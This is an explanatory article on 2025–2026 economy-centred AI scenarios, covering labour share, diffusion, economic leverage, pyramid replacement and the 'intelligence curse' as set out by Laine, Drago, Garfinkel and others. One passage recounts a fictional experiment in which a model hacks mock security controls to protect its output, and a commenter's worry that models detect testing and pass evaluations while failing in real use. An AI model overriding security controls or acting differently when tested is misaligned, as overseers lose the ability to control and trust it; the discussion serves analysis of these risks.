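# Economy-centred AI scenarios of job loss and elite entrenchment, 2025–2026

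## Economy-centred scenarios and the terms they use

An economy-centred scenario is a story or essay about the future of artificial intelligence whose main events are changes in jobs, markets, ownership and political bargaining power. Several writers published such scenarios in 2025 and 2026. In them, the AI does what its owners tell it to do, often very well, and does not malfunction or rebel. The harm comes afterwards, as people lose their jobs, businesses lose their customers, a small group collects most of the income, and governments have less and less reason to care about people who no longer earn anything. The Intelligence Curse, an essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine published in April 2025, predicts that AI will "remove the need for regular people in our economy".

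In a takeover scenario, by contrast, AI systems with goals of their own escape human control and seize power. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting non-profit.

The two kinds of scenario overlap. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how humans could slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI plotting against them. The early steps resemble those of an economy-centred scenario, with firms replacing workers because it is profitable, but they think much of the power could end up with AI systems rather than the people who own them.

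### Stories with dates in them

Many of these works are dated scenarios, which tell a story by month or year and include figures and named institutions, real or thinly disguised. CitriniResearch's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), for example, is written as an investment memo dated 30 June 2028 and opens with that morning's unemployment figure, 10.2%. In the preface, CitriniResearch calls it "a scenario, not a prediction".

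A forecast that gives US unemployment a 30% chance of passing 10% before 2029 can be scored alongside others, since about thirty of every hundred forecasts made at 30% should come true. A scenario instead describes one of many possible sequences of events. If it contains ten events, each 80% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. Each added date or figure makes the scenario more vivid but less likely to happen as written. A scenario is therefore better judged by whether each event would really cause the next than by whether its number for a given month is right.

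Scenarios differ in how far they are meant as forecasts. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) attaches no probabilities to its scenarios and offers them as a way to compare assumptions. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* did aim at predictive accuracy, but 2027 was only the single most likely year for AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people). Its authors' median dates were later, which is possible because one year can be more likely than any other even when most of the probability falls after it.

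Scenarios can be useful without predicting the future. Peter McCrory, an Anthropic economist and one of Korinek's co-authors, said in Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) that they let people plan, and that people have some say in which future comes about. This makes scenarios hard to judge in hindsight, because a warning that leads a government to act may look like a mistake a few years later.

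### The economics

Diffusion is the spread of a technology from first availability to routine use across firms and households. If a law office has an AI system that can review any contract but uses it on only 40 of every 100, diffusion there is 40%. Korinek and colleagues also distinguish between what AI can do and how much it is used. In one of their worked examples, AI can affect 30% of the economy's tasks and firms use it on 40% of the occasions when those tasks arise, so AI is involved in 12% of the work. Much of the disagreement over jobs is about the gap between these two shares, the 30% of tasks AI can affect and the 12% of work in which it is used. In a paper on AI and labour for the Carnegie Endowment, Tawil lists the pace of diffusion, the speed of technical progress and the ability of AI to replace workers among the main reasons why forecasts diverge so sharply.

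The labour share is the part of national income paid to workers in wages and benefits. The rest goes to owners of capital as profits, dividends, rent and interest. If a bakery has $100 left after buying flour and fuel and pays $60 of it to its staff, its labour share is 60%. Kulveit and colleagues describe a US labour share that stayed near 60% for over a century. McGeever (2026), in *US workers' share of GDP at an all-time low*, reported 53.8% in February, and Axios' *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026) reported a new low in August. Statisticians measure the share in several ways, so the difference between 60% and 53.8% does not precisely measure the decline. AI does not account for all of the decline either. Axios traces the worsening of labour's position to the five years since the pandemic.

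An example from CitriniResearch can show how this number changes when a firm buys computing instead of paying wages. A company used to spend $100 million a year on employees and $5 million on AI, and now spends $70 million on employees and $20 million on AI. Suppose that in each year it has $150 million to divide after paying for everything else.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | $100m | $70m |
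| Payments for AI | $5m | $20m |
| Left for the owners | $45m | $60m |
| Wages as a share of the total | 67% | 47% |

Of the $30 million that left the payroll, half went to the AI supplier and half to the firm's owners. Some of the supplier's half comes back as wages, since data centres employ engineers and builders. If a quarter of all AI spending ends up as somebody's pay, the labour share falls from 67.5% to 50%, which is still a big drop. (Competition might also force the firm to cut its prices. Then customers get part of the owners' gain, including customers who have just lost their jobs.)

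The size of the saving matters less than one might expect. When a machine takes over a task, Korinek and colleagues point out, the whole wage bill for that task moves to capital, even if the machine is only slightly cheaper. An AI system that reviews a contract for $99 where a lawyer charged $100 costs labour $100 and saves the economy $1. In their model the main effect on the labour share is a proportional fall of roughly

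(1 − ρ) × ψ × m × d

where m is the fraction of tasks that AI affects, d is diffusion, ψ is the fraction of AI use that replaces a worker instead of helping one, and ρ is the number of new human tasks that appear for each automated one. Take the 12% from above, let half of it be outright replacement, and assume no new tasks. The labour share then falls by about 6% of its own value, from 60% to a little over 56%. Two further effects pull in opposite directions. The tasks that people still do become the bottleneck, so buyers spend relatively more on them, which props the share up. Meanwhile the rush for equipment raises the return on capital, which pushes the share down.

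Pay need not fall when labour's share of income does. Trammell (2026), in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, gives the example of Italians, who receive a small share of the world's income but earn more than they would if they were the only people in the world. A working paper, *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026), goes further and estimates that the falling labour share accounted for 16% of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. To explain a collapse in wages, a scenario therefore needs more than a falling labour share.

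Whether cheap machines raise or lower the labour share depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms replace labour with capital when their relative cost changes. The elasticity between left and right shoes is zero, because nobody makes do with extra right shoes when left shoes double in price. *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht, 2026) gives an example with an elasticity of 2, in which wages rise 10% relative to the cost of equipment and firms respond by using 20% more equipment relative to labour.

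If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 1, a fall in the relative cost of capital brings a proportionate rise in its use, and the split of income stays the same, as Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026) explains. Above 1, cheaper machines give their owners a growing share of income. Below 1, cheaper machines make workers the scarce input, and the labour share rises. Albrecht notes that most estimates are well below 1. Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel accept that this has been true in the past but, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, expect AI to change it.

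Discussions of whether AI will substitute for workers are easily confused, because "substitution" can mean replacing a person with a machine within a task or replacing one task with another. In the model of Korinek and colleagues, people and machines are perfect substitutes within a single task, but the elasticity of substitution across tasks is only 0.5. A law firm could therefore use AI for every contract review and still want more people to argue in court.

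The marginal propensity to consume is the share of an extra dollar of income that its recipient spends. In an invented example, a waiter might spend $90 of an extra $100 in tips, while a millionaire might spend $20 of an extra $100 in dividends. Moving the $100 from the waiter to the millionaire would then reduce shops' sales by $70. The direction of this effect is plausible, since Trammell and Patel cite research showing that the rich have tended to save more than the poor.

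The missing $70 can still be spent. If the millionaire's savings help pay for a new data centre, electricians earn some of the money and spend it. Any scenario in which demand collapses needs a reason why such investment doesn't make up for the lost spending. The model by Korinek and colleagues can't settle this, because they left out how layoffs reduce spending and so cause more layoffs.

### Economic leverage and the vote

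Economic leverage is the bargaining power citizens have because states and firms need their work, taxes and spending.

Workers have leverage because they can withhold their work, either by striking or by leaving for a competitor. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine argue that Silicon Valley companies provide free meals and laundry service because their employees are hard to replace. An employer that can use AI workers has less to fear from strikes or departures. AI can also weaken workers' leverage without anyone losing a job. According to *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), management by algorithm already splits collective bargaining positions into individual ones.

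Less visibly, taxes on wages give a government that depends on them a financial reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and employed. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) puts the tax on a worker at about a third of the cost of employing one. When an AI agent does the same job, the value becomes profit margin or capital gain, which governments tax far less. Taxing AI companies more would repair the budget, but it wouldn't restore the government's financial reason to build schools. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, compares a government funded this way to an oil state, which has little incentive to look after its people because its money comes from oil.

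Spending also gives people power. Kulveit and colleagues put US consumer spending at around 70% of GDP, and firms mostly make what people with money will buy. People use this power deliberately in boycotts, but ordinary shopping matters far more. Most people's spending depends on a wage, so they tend to lose this power when they lose their work. People who live on dividends or state payments keep it.

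Unlike leverage, the vote in a democracy is equal for all citizens, whatever they earn, and they keep it if they lose their jobs. But voting influences governments at elections, while leverage works every day and influences companies as well. Leverage even has some force under dictators, who also need soldiers, clerks and taxpayers. Kulveit and colleagues make a slightly different distinction. They group voting with consumer choice as explicit controls, and contrast both with the implicit influence that comes from a society's reliance on human labour.

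*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, treats politics as the remedy for some forms of disempowerment. Pensioners offer some evidence that votes can give people influence even when they have little work to withhold, since politicians in rich democracies still court them. Drago and Laine would answer that votes have force partly because leaders depend on citizens in other ways. In *The Intelligence Curse*, they argue that citizens can remove their leaders because the leaders cannot have an economy or an army without them. The example of pensioners doesn't refute this, because pensioners live among workers whom the state still needs. No democracy has yet had an electorate made up almost entirely of people with little work to withhold.

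### Three premises

Writers who use all these terms still reach very different endings, mainly because they make different assumptions about how fast AI spreads, who owns the returns, and what governments do.

Labour markets can absorb a good deal of job loss if it happens slowly. With careers of about forty years, about 2.5% of workers retire each year. If a tenth of office jobs disappear over twenty years, employers can manage most of it by not replacing people who leave. Over two years, the same loss is 5% a year, and layoffs are hard to avoid.

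Ownership matters because the labour share measures how much income goes to capital, not who owns that capital. If every household owned an equal share of every company, people might live comfortably even with a labour share of 20%. But Trammell and Patel report that 42% of Americans owned no stocks in 2022. Concentrated ownership is also why job loss leads to elite entrenchment, in which those who hold wealth and power keep them and others have little chance to rise.

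*Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of how 33 parliaments discuss AI and work, argues that it is too narrow to think of governments only as compensating people after they lose out, because citizens also have preferences about the pace and direction of the technology. A government might slow AI down, steer it towards helping workers, tax it, or do nothing. Korinek and colleagues leave political economy out of their model, whereas Drago and Laine make it central to their account. The timing of a response may matter as much as its content. *Position* urges governments to tax AI before they lose their incentive to do so. A tax that takes a legislature five years to pass would be in time if AI spread over twenty years, but too late if it spread over two.

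## February 2025: "A History of the Future" and the slow end of office work

Rudolf Laine published *A History of the Future, 2025-2040* (2025) under the name L Rudolf L, first in three parts on the blog No Set Gauge and then as one piece on 17 February 2025. *AI 2027* came out that April, as did *The Intelligence Curse*, which Laine co-wrote. *A History of the Future* follows software, robots, politics and culture through fifteen years, with named companies and invented model numbers.

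Scott Alexander, a blogger who also worked on *AI 2027*, described it in Astral Codex Ten's *Links For February 2025* (2025) as an extremely slow takeoff that assumes someone will solve alignment. (Takeoff is the field's word for the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Alignment means getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intended.)

The scenario centres on the economy because it assumes that researchers learn to align AI. By 2027 in the story, they know how to make a model corrigible, meaning that it stays open to having its goals corrected. In one experiment, Anthropic's staff take a model so determined to write a sad novel that it hacks through mock security controls to protect the text. They alter its internals and get a model just as determined to write a happy one. Laine says little about how anyone would achieve this beyond mentioning promising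 research in 2025 and 2026. One commenter thought the passage somewhat plausible and very important if true, but worried that models would soon recognise when researchers were testing them. A training method could then do well on the tests and still fail in real use. If the commenter is right, the later chapters might have to describe an AI takeover.

### Software becomes nearly free

By 2026 in Laine's story, AI can write almost any program. A year later, a simple app costs a few dollars to make, and very complicated software costs between $100 and $10,000. Secondary school students rebuild Windows from scratch because they want one extra feature.

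This is bad for companies that sell software, since anyone can copy their products. Prices fall, and investors come to believe that only firms with captive customers or network effects will survive. Customers change their habits slowly, so there is no immediate wave of bankruptcies. The market corrects near the end of 2026, after investors notice the threat to the big technology companies, OpenAI's much-advertised new model proves unreliable, and people grow a little bored with AI. The bad news lasts a few months for most people.

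Employment changes less than one might expect. Big technology companies hire more people, partly to supervise all the new products and partly because managers enjoy having large teams. But they almost stop hiring new software engineers, and other employers cut back on entry-level office staff, because not hiring someone is much easier than firing them. The young people who lose out are few and seldom vote, so politicians largely ignore them.

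In "A History of the Future," one dollar buys, by late 2027, what an exceptional engineer could do in a day in 2020. Everyone can buy the same engineering work, so companies have to compete and pass most of the savings on to customers. An investor can spend $100,000 a year on many AI-run companies, most of which fail. A few find a small niche, such as a bidding system for school lunches in a dozen Brazilian schools, which brings in tens of thousands of dollars. The whole portfolio earns somewhat more than the stock market, and less each year. The large gains go to owners of things that are harder to copy, such as the leading AI companies (OpenAI is worth about $10 trillion in 2028) and, later, robots.

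The more independent AI agents that arrive in 2027 also have less work to do than expected, because simple chains of AI calls, which programmers set up the year before, already do most of the routine digital work. Office workers have used the time saved to work fewer hours, and their managers have kept them on.

### Humans "in the loop"

By 2028, Americans can easily imagine the end of office work, though it has not yet happened to most of them. A populist wing of the Democratic Party proposes laws requiring a human "in the loop" for many corporate and government decisions. Critics object that people will just glance at what the AI has done, approve it and collect a salary. The cleverer defenders of these laws reply that this is intended, because a universal basic income paid through pointless jobs would disturb society less than mass unemployment. Asked why the government shouldn't simply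 send everyone money, they say the country is not yet rich enough.

The Republicans call the plan a jobs programme for Democratic voters, and they win the presidency that year, helped by a strong economy. The European Union passes a milder version of the law. It narrowly decides against a tax on AI because officials fear companies would take their work elsewhere.

Alexander found this the most interesting part of the scenario, and compared future office jobs to the hereditary jobs of American dockworkers. His summary attributes the survival of these jobs mostly to regulation. In the story, though, American offices are already full of people with little to do by the end of the 2020s, after the party opposed to the bill has won the election. At that point companies have their own reasons for keeping staff. The law matters more in the 2030s, when companies complain that it stops them from making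 cuts.

### Why firms keep staff they don't need

A typical office worker around 2030 spends a few hours a day attending a team meeting, checking on the AI systems, having a ritual conversation with a manager and approving the decisions that need a human signature. The worker spends the rest of the day chatting and looking at a phone, feeling quietly a little guilty.

A company in this position could save a lot of money by firing most of its staff, and some try. This sometimes works, but sometimes the company discovers that someone it fired knew something essential or kept a project on track, and it can no longer work out who that was. Some companies build AI systems to identify indispensable employees before making cuts. These systems need data on how the organisation really works, and employees have good reason to withhold it.

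Managers are also reluctant to replace staff with AI. Those who don't understand the technical work are afraid of breaking something, and those who do understand it would be shrinking their own departments. A company that announces mass layoffs may also be vilified by an online mob, hostile politicians and many influencers with AI film studios. In Laine's more extreme cases, former employees start AI-assisted revenge cults, a few of which kill people.

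The owners tolerate all this because profits have risen, with revenue growing for several years without any growth in staff. Firing people would raise profits further, but few executives want to risk a disaster for a gain they don't urgently need. The exceptions are firms in crisis and firms with unusually ruthless or capable leaders. OpenAI has got rid of almost all its human employees by 2030.

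If firms avoid mass layoffs but don't replace people who leave, the retirement rate largely determines how fast workers are displaced. With about 2.5% of workers retiring each year, an office that hires nobody still has 78% of its staff after ten years. A jump in AI ability from one year to the next barely changes this pace. Unemployment statistics would also be slow to show the damage, because most of the people affected would never have been hired.

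Comfortable profits are the weak point, because a company can afford idle staff only as long as its competitors have them too or can't undercut it. Laine thinks this holds for a while in banking and health care, where competition is too weak to force quick adoption of AI. In the story, Sam Altman runs a secret project from 2027 that builds AI-run rivals to established companies. The rivals beat some health insurers but often fail elsewhere, because the project's planners underestimate how much specialised knowledge the old firms have. By 2030 the remaining targets are better prepared.

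That only delays the problem. In the early 2030s, firms with human staff compete with one another, with fully automated firms and with foreign companies. Some firms cut corners on human oversight, although governments use AI to check compliance, and others move to countries with looser rules. The slow decline of office work therefore depends on competition staying mild for about a decade, but in Laine's own account of the software industry, AI quickly makes competition fierce.

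Mr Beastly objected to Laine's claim about hacking and wrote a faster version of the scenario, *An Alternate History of the Future, 2025-2040*. In Laine's 2026, new AI-written code is fairly secure, but anyone with a subscription to a good model can attack older programs. Mr Beastly doubts that the world could repair its old software in time. In one of the two alternatives, AI systems replace all human-written software in 2028 and office unemployment rises sharply, while factories and building sites hire more people than ever. The firms in Laine's scenario keep staff partly because nothing forces them to rebuild their operations, but a security emergency could force them to.

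### The young, the contractors and the robot owners

In Laine's scenario, firms treat their existing employees much more gently than everyone else. Young people looking for a first job in 2030 have far worse prospects than the generation before them. Charm and conformity count for more than intellect, which no longer earns people much.

Foreign contractors fare worse still. A company that replaces a call centre in Manila with AI saves money without upsetting its own staff or voters, so companies do this early, some in 2025 and 2026. Poor countries can no longer grow by exporting services, and India and the Philippines suffer most. Workers in rich countries move back into manufacturing and demand tariffs, which closes off growth through exports of goods as well. Both groups have less power than the office workers to make trouble for the companies.

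Robots then threaten manual work. In 2033, manufacturers ship about 40 million humanoid robots, which do the work of roughly 80 million people because they can work longer hours. By 2034, robots can in principle do all the work of plumbers, electricians, builders and farm workers.

The Republicans respond with the PROSPER Act, which is meant to spread ownership. It bars robot makers from selling household services directly. Instead, an ordinary American can borrow from the government, buy ten plumbing robots and obtain a licence to rent them out in one small territory, usually with 30,000 to 150,000 residents. The robots do the plumbing and an AI does the accounts. The owner does very little, but is officially a small-business owner rather than a welfare recipient.

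Plumbing robots are all much alike, so if a territory has many licence holders, they compete until nobody makes a profit. Licences are therefore valuable only if they are scarce, and the people with the best local connections work to keep newcomers out. The law was meant to spread ownership, but it entrenches local elites, and marrying into one of their families becomes a common ambition. Licences that are guaranteed to be scarce will always exclude most people. A public fund that owned the robots and paid everyone a dividend would solve this problem, but it would look like the welfare the law's supporters wanted to avoid.

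### People the state no longer needs

By the late 2030s the American elite of senior politicians, billionaires and their advisers still feels some duty towards everyone else, but less and less as its members realise that their position no longer depends on the public. Laine already uses the phrase "intelligence curse" for this loss of interest in citizens. Members of the elite care mostly about their standing with one another and about beating China.

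The Chinese leadership has similar priorities, and in 2034 it tells citizens to accept stagnant living standards, at about $37,000 a head, while the state puts its resources into robots. Then North Korea, which now has a robot army and an automated economy, lets much of its population starve and sterilises the rest, apart from some 10,000 officials. After this, the Chinese Communist Party goes through an internal power struggle and commits itself to keeping at least one billion Han Chinese alive in perpetuity, free to have children, with a standard of living like that of someone spending $40,000 a year in a rich country in 2025. In return, the Party keeps permanent control of ideology, culture and strategy.

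This is generous compared with North Korea, but China has about 1.4 billion people, so the Party could keep its promise while the population fell by hundreds of millions. The promise also covers only the Han majority. Laine later mentions Xinjiang, the homeland of the Uyghurs, among the regions that machines run without human involvement.

Laine's reply to a reader's comment may explain why leaders would make such a promise to people who can't threaten them. The reader had suggested that AI company employees with strong altruistic beliefs would be the main protection against the worst outcomes. Laine disagreed and put more weight on how national elites see themselves. In this timeline, American leaders think of themselves as lovers of freedom, and Chinese leaders as guardians of a civilisation. Laine cited Christopher Brown's book *Moral Capital*, which in Laine's summary argues that early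 British opposition to slavery owed more to Britons' pride in being a uniquely liberal people than to concern for the enslaved.

The example supports Laine's point that powerful people sometimes restrain themselves for the sake of their self-image. It also shows how slowly this can work, since Parliament did not abolish slavery in most of the empire until 1833. And such restraint protects only the people included in that self-image, as the promise to the Han shows. Another commenter concluded that citizens should ask for such guarantees now, perhaps through a constitutional amendment in the United States, because they will be harder to get later.

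In Laine's ending, competition is a further danger because elites who decline to compete lose their influence to those who do, and governments find it hard to spend more than 1% of their resources on people. That 1% might be plenty, since the world's manufacturing output in 2040 is worth over a thousand times what it was in 2025, and 1% of it would be more than ten times the 2025 total. In the comments, Laine argued that more intelligence makes competition tighter and leaves less to spare, but also saw a plausible case for a future where the existing order is locked in permanently. A commenter answered that preserving human values would take such a small share of an AI economy that even harsh competition need not destroy them. On these figures most people could live comfortably, but only as long as someone else chose to pay for it.

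### How fast can a robot economy grow?

The longest-running argument in the comments was about speed. A reader complained that AI progress seemed to slow down mysteriously around 2030. Laine answered that it doesn't slow down, and that after about 2028 AI systems do AI research at unprecedented speed, though they sometimes have to wait for expensive experiments. But by then hardly anything else in the economy is limited by a lack of intelligence, so nobody notices the improvement. A commenter replied that the two sides disagreed about what superintelligence could do in the physical world. The commenter guessed, very uncertainly, that a robot economy growing about as fast as grass was only a year or two away, while Laine seemed to expect the economy to double about once a year for decades.

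One commenter used Mars to show how much the doubling time matters. If America and China landed enough equipment to cover one square mile with robot factories, the factories would have to double nearly 26 times to cover the planet's 55 million or so square miles. At one doubling a year, that would take until about 2055, which is Laine's date. The commenter found this rate reasonable for technology slightly better than today's, because Tesla's factories took about a year to build and about a year to produce their own weight in goods. But grass and algae can double in a week or less, and factories that doubled every week would cover Mars in six months.

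On Earth, Laine's robots multiply faster than once a year. The story gives these totals, counted by how many human workers it would take to do the same work:

| Year | Robot labour, in human workers | Growth over the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 1 billion | |
| 2036 | 3 billion | 3 times |
| 2037 | 15 billion | 5 times |
| 2038 | 90 billion | 6 times |
| 2039 | 600 billion | 6.7 times |
| 2040 | 4.5 trillion | 7.5 times |

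That is a 4,500-fold increase in five years, or one doubling about every five months, which is fast by ordinary standards. The disagreement over this part of the story is whether the doubling time is five months or one week.

Laine's case rests on bottlenecks. Robots learn to move from real-world data, which takes time to collect, and factories need metal, energy, land and permits. Until the early 2030s, the AI systems are also no better than people at long projects with no clear measure of success, which helps explain why American growth is only 5% a year in 2031 and 2032. The sceptics think that far superhuman AI would soon overcome these limits. One of them asked what would stop AI companies from teaching their models to handle long projects by 2031, and the story gives little reason beyond such training being slow and expensive. Another commenter was more sympathetic to Laine, arguing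 that companies cannot keep increasing computing power so quickly after 2030 and that better algorithms might not make up the difference.

Grass can copy itself in a week, so physics allows replication that fast. But grass builds itself from air, water and a little soil, while a robot needs mined metals and computer chips. Nobody has shown that a machine made of those materials could reproduce nearly that fast, however clever its designer.

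The slow, decade-long end of office work in Laine's scenario depends on how fast robot capacity grows. The Republicans campaign on the PROSPER Act in 2032 and pass it in 2033. Robot capacity grows about fourfold a year in the early 2030s, so it doubles twice in the time they take to pass the law. If the economy grew as fast as grass, robot capacity would double about fifty times in the same period.

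## April 2025: "The Intelligence Curse" and why states might stop investing in people

*A History of the Future* ends with leaders losing interest in citizens they no longer need. Two months later, *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) gave a general explanation of why this might happen. When a reader called the series an implausible scenario, Laine answered that it was "not a scenario" but a class of concerns that could apply in many scenarios.

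"The Intelligence Curse" argues that as AI becomes cheaper than people, first at office work and later at nearly everything, firms stop employing them. Profits and tax revenue then come from AI and from the land, energy and machines it needs. States and companies therefore gain nothing by educating people, paying them or keeping them healthy, and people without work have too little bargaining power to demand these things.

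### From a hiring slowdown to a firm without staff

Drago and Laine imagine a large company that bought laptops for all its employees in the 2000s. The laptops made people more productive but couldn't replace them, because nobody could give a laptop a task in plain English. In 2030, an AI company offers a system that does any junior employee's tasks 20% faster and 10% better. It does one person's work for $10,000 a year, a saving of at least 80%, which implies that a junior costs at least $50,000. A company with 200 juniors could save $8 million a year by replacing them, and if it didn't, a competitor that did could undercut it.

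Most firms wouldn't fire everyone at once, since the first systems will have faults and mass layoffs look bad. Drago and Laine expect them to start by hiring fewer people. They call what follows pyramid replacement, meaning automation that removes a firm's junior staff first and then moves up the ranks. (A typical firm has many juniors at the bottom and a few executives at the top.) It has six stages:

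| Stage | What happens to the staff | What brings it about |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The firm hires fewer entry-level staff | AI does simple tasks cheaply, and nobody has to lose a job |
| 2 | Entry-level hiring ends, and the firm hires far fewer juniors | Newer systems work longer without help |
| 3 | The entry-level staff are gone, and some managers follow | A recession or a bad quarter gives the firm a reason for layoffs |
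| 4 | AI does almost every job | Shareholders want the savings that competitors have already made |
| 5 | Only the top executives remain | Senior managers now make the AI's work worse |
| 6 | AI runs the firm from day to day | The board decides that AI makes better decisions than the executives |

Drago and Laine call stage 6 the most speculative part of the argument and expect only a few firms to reach it. Good taste, long-term planning and local knowledge might give human chief executives an advantage for years.

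They also concede that many things could slow the earlier stages. Regulators, unions and sceptical managers may resist, AI may stay expensive, and some firms face little competition. A long period without a recession would also slow these stages, because firms would lack an excuse for layoffs. The process would also be uneven. Software engineers may lose their jobs before equally senior people in other departments, while senior staff in fields that depend on prestige or personal relationships may keep theirs much longer. AI may also struggle with long tasks that have no clear measure of success, as it does in Laine's story. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)* (2025), Drago discussed another barrier, the tacit knowledge that employees have never written down.

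Laine's own story, *A History of the Future*, depends on these barriers, and companies in it stay near stage 2 for years. Drago and Laine describe the story in a footnote as roughly their median expectation. In the essay, however, a company that keeps its juniors gets "crushed by competition". Both could be right about different industries, but governments would have perhaps ten years to respond in the story's version and two or three in the essay's.

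Pyramid replacement also depends on AI continuing to improve. Firms hire juniors partly to train the next generation of managers. A firm that stops hiring them saves money now but will have few candidates for middle management in ten years. If AI can manage projects by then, the firm moves on to stage 4. If it can't, experienced people become scarce, their pay rises, and the firm has to start hiring juniors again.

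People who lose office jobs might find other work, but Drago and Laine doubt that it would pay well. They cite a model by the economists Korinek and Suh in which wages eventually collapse as machines take over the remaining tasks. In another version of the model, machines remain unable to do some tasks, and wages fall sharply but later recover. They also quote the researcher Matthew Barnett, who guesses that wages have about a one in three chance of falling below subsistence before 2045, and two in three before 2125. On that estimate, wages would probably stay above subsistence for the next twenty years. Barnett reasons that a large increase in AI workers would make capital and land the scarce inputs, so their owners would collect most of the income. AI systems can also work for less than it costs to feed a person.

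### Living on oil, and living on AI

Powerful organisations look after people partly because people have economic leverage. Drago and Laine add that people can also threaten an organisation's hold on power by voting or revolting.

Citizens already have little economic leverage in rentier states, which live mainly on income from a resource such as oil instead of taxing their citizens. These states tend to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with more varied economies, a pattern economists call the resource curse. Drago and Laine accept that it has several causes but emphasise the government's incentives. A government that lives on oil needs wells, roads and a port, but a better school costs it money without producing more oil. The Democratic Republic of Congo has minerals worth an estimated $24 trillion, but nearly three quarters of its people live on less than $2.15 a day.

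The intelligence curse is the same problem with AI in place of oil. AI companies would charge every other business to use their systems, and governments would tax the AI companies. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average rich country in 2022. Drago and Laine suggest watching this share, because a government that depends on a few companies as heavily as Saudi Arabia depends on oil would have little financial reason to care about anyone else. They argue that people's preference for human workers may not save many jobs. Most parents, for example, would still want a human teacher, but the state would no longer earn anything by funding schools.

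"The Intelligence Curse" predicts that AI income will be worse for citizens than oil income. An oil state still needs some oil workers, soldiers and officials, but AI and robots could replace all of them. Oil can also run out or lose its customers, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries. Saudi Arabia is trying to do this, and has also started to treat women better. AI would keep improving, so its owners would have no such reason.

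Oil states also sell to foreign customers, who have money because they work. If AI replaced workers everywhere, it is less clear who would buy anything. Drago and Laine answer that companies and governments would trade land, energy, computing power and robots with one another, so cafés would close but energy companies would do better than ever. The owners of these resources would decide what the economy produced, and they might want to colonise Mars or simply protect their own position.

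The analogy is weaker in one respect, because oil earns a rent from its scarcity and competitors can make more AI. If a dozen companies offer equally good systems, they will drive the price down towards the cost of running them. The profits would then go to whoever owns the things that stay scarce, such as land and power plants. The income might be spread more widely, but it would still not come from ordinary people's work.

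### Norway, Congo and Oman

Norway is the obvious counterexample. Its oil fund holds over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 for each citizen, and its people are among the richest and best educated in the world. Drago and Laine call this a miracle of good government. When Norway discovered oil, it already had a stable democracy, honest officials, working courts and a watchful press. They cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Few countries start from Norway's position, and by one measure freedom has declined worldwide every year for nineteen years.

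The figures in "The Intelligence Curse" show that the source of a government's money can't fully explain how it treats its citizens. Norway gets about 30% of its revenue from oil and Congo gets about a third from mining, yet they treat their citizens very differently. Norway isn't a clean test of the AI case, though, because most of its adults work and pay taxes. It shows that a democracy can share a windfall fairly while it still needs its people's work and taxes.

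A reader who commented on *The Intelligence Curse* didn't believe the usual account of the resource curse, because Norway and Congo differ in too many ways for a comparison to prove anything. One of the two writers replied with quotations from political scientists, including a 1997 book by Terry Lynn Karl that has nearly 5,000 citations. But a popular explanation can still be wrong, and cause and effect may also run the other way. Businesses avoid countries with corrupt courts, so minerals make up a large share of what those countries produce. Poverty and dependence on minerals would then occur together even if the minerals did no harm.

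Oman and Equatorial Guinea make a better comparison. Both were very poor in the early 1970s, each had one ruler for decades, and both earned just over $8,000 per person a year from their resources between 1995 and 2014. Child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Drago and Laine take this example from the political scientists Eibl and Hertog, who argue that autocrats build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt, as Oman's ruler did.

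This supports a narrower claim than the resource curse. Two rulers with similar incomes treated their people very differently, and the one who treated them better had more to fear from them. If that fear explains the difference, AI is dangerous mainly because it could remove the threat. Drago and Laine expect that a government with advanced AI could detect nearly every plot and that cheap armed drones could defeat an uprising. They also note that a ruler who gives in to a threat can return to repression later. They conclude that autocracies with such AI will succumb to the curse, and that democracy is probably necessary to avoid it.

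### Garfinkel and Carvalho on why democracy needs workers

Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, argued that democracy depends on the value of people's work before *The Intelligence Curse* did, in a 2021 essay called "Is Democracy a Fad?". States have existed for about five thousand years, and nearly all of them were dictatorships until the last two hundred. A social trend can last about two centuries and still end, as European witch-hunting did. Democracy in ancient Greece also faded after a few centuries.

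Garfinkel explained the timing with a theory by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in which elites accept democracy when they lose little by it or when refusing is dangerous. Landowners had a lot to lose, because voters could divide a large estate into small farms. Factories are harder to divide, and their owners can threaten to build the next one elsewhere. Factory owners also benefit from educated workers, so they have less reason to oppose public schools. Meanwhile, people in cities can gather in crowds more easily, and governments came to need mass armies, whose soldiers could demand something in return.

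Full automation would undo most of this. Strikes would be pointless, and machines could suppress protests. Elites would also have more to fear from elections, because most voters would live on welfare payments and could vote for heavy redistribution without much harm to production. Garfinkel therefore thought democracy might flourish only in the period between industrialisation and automation. He gave about an 80% chance that, if people and states still exist in a thousand years, a substantially smaller share of people will live in democracies than today. A reader thought this too confident without better data on how often two-century trends last. Garfinkel acknowledged that some do, such as the spread of Christianity and Islam.

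Jean-Paul Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, reached a similar conclusion three months before Drago and Laine's series came out. His paper, *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025), deliberately explores a catastrophe that might be unlikely, and it includes no mathematical model or probabilities. Carvalho assumes that AI soon matches people at a wide range of mental work and that governments won't slow it down, because they are competing with China and need economic growth to pay for pensions and health care. When earlier machines replaced physical work, people moved into jobs that required more thought. Carvalho doubts that there will be other jobs for people to move into this time.

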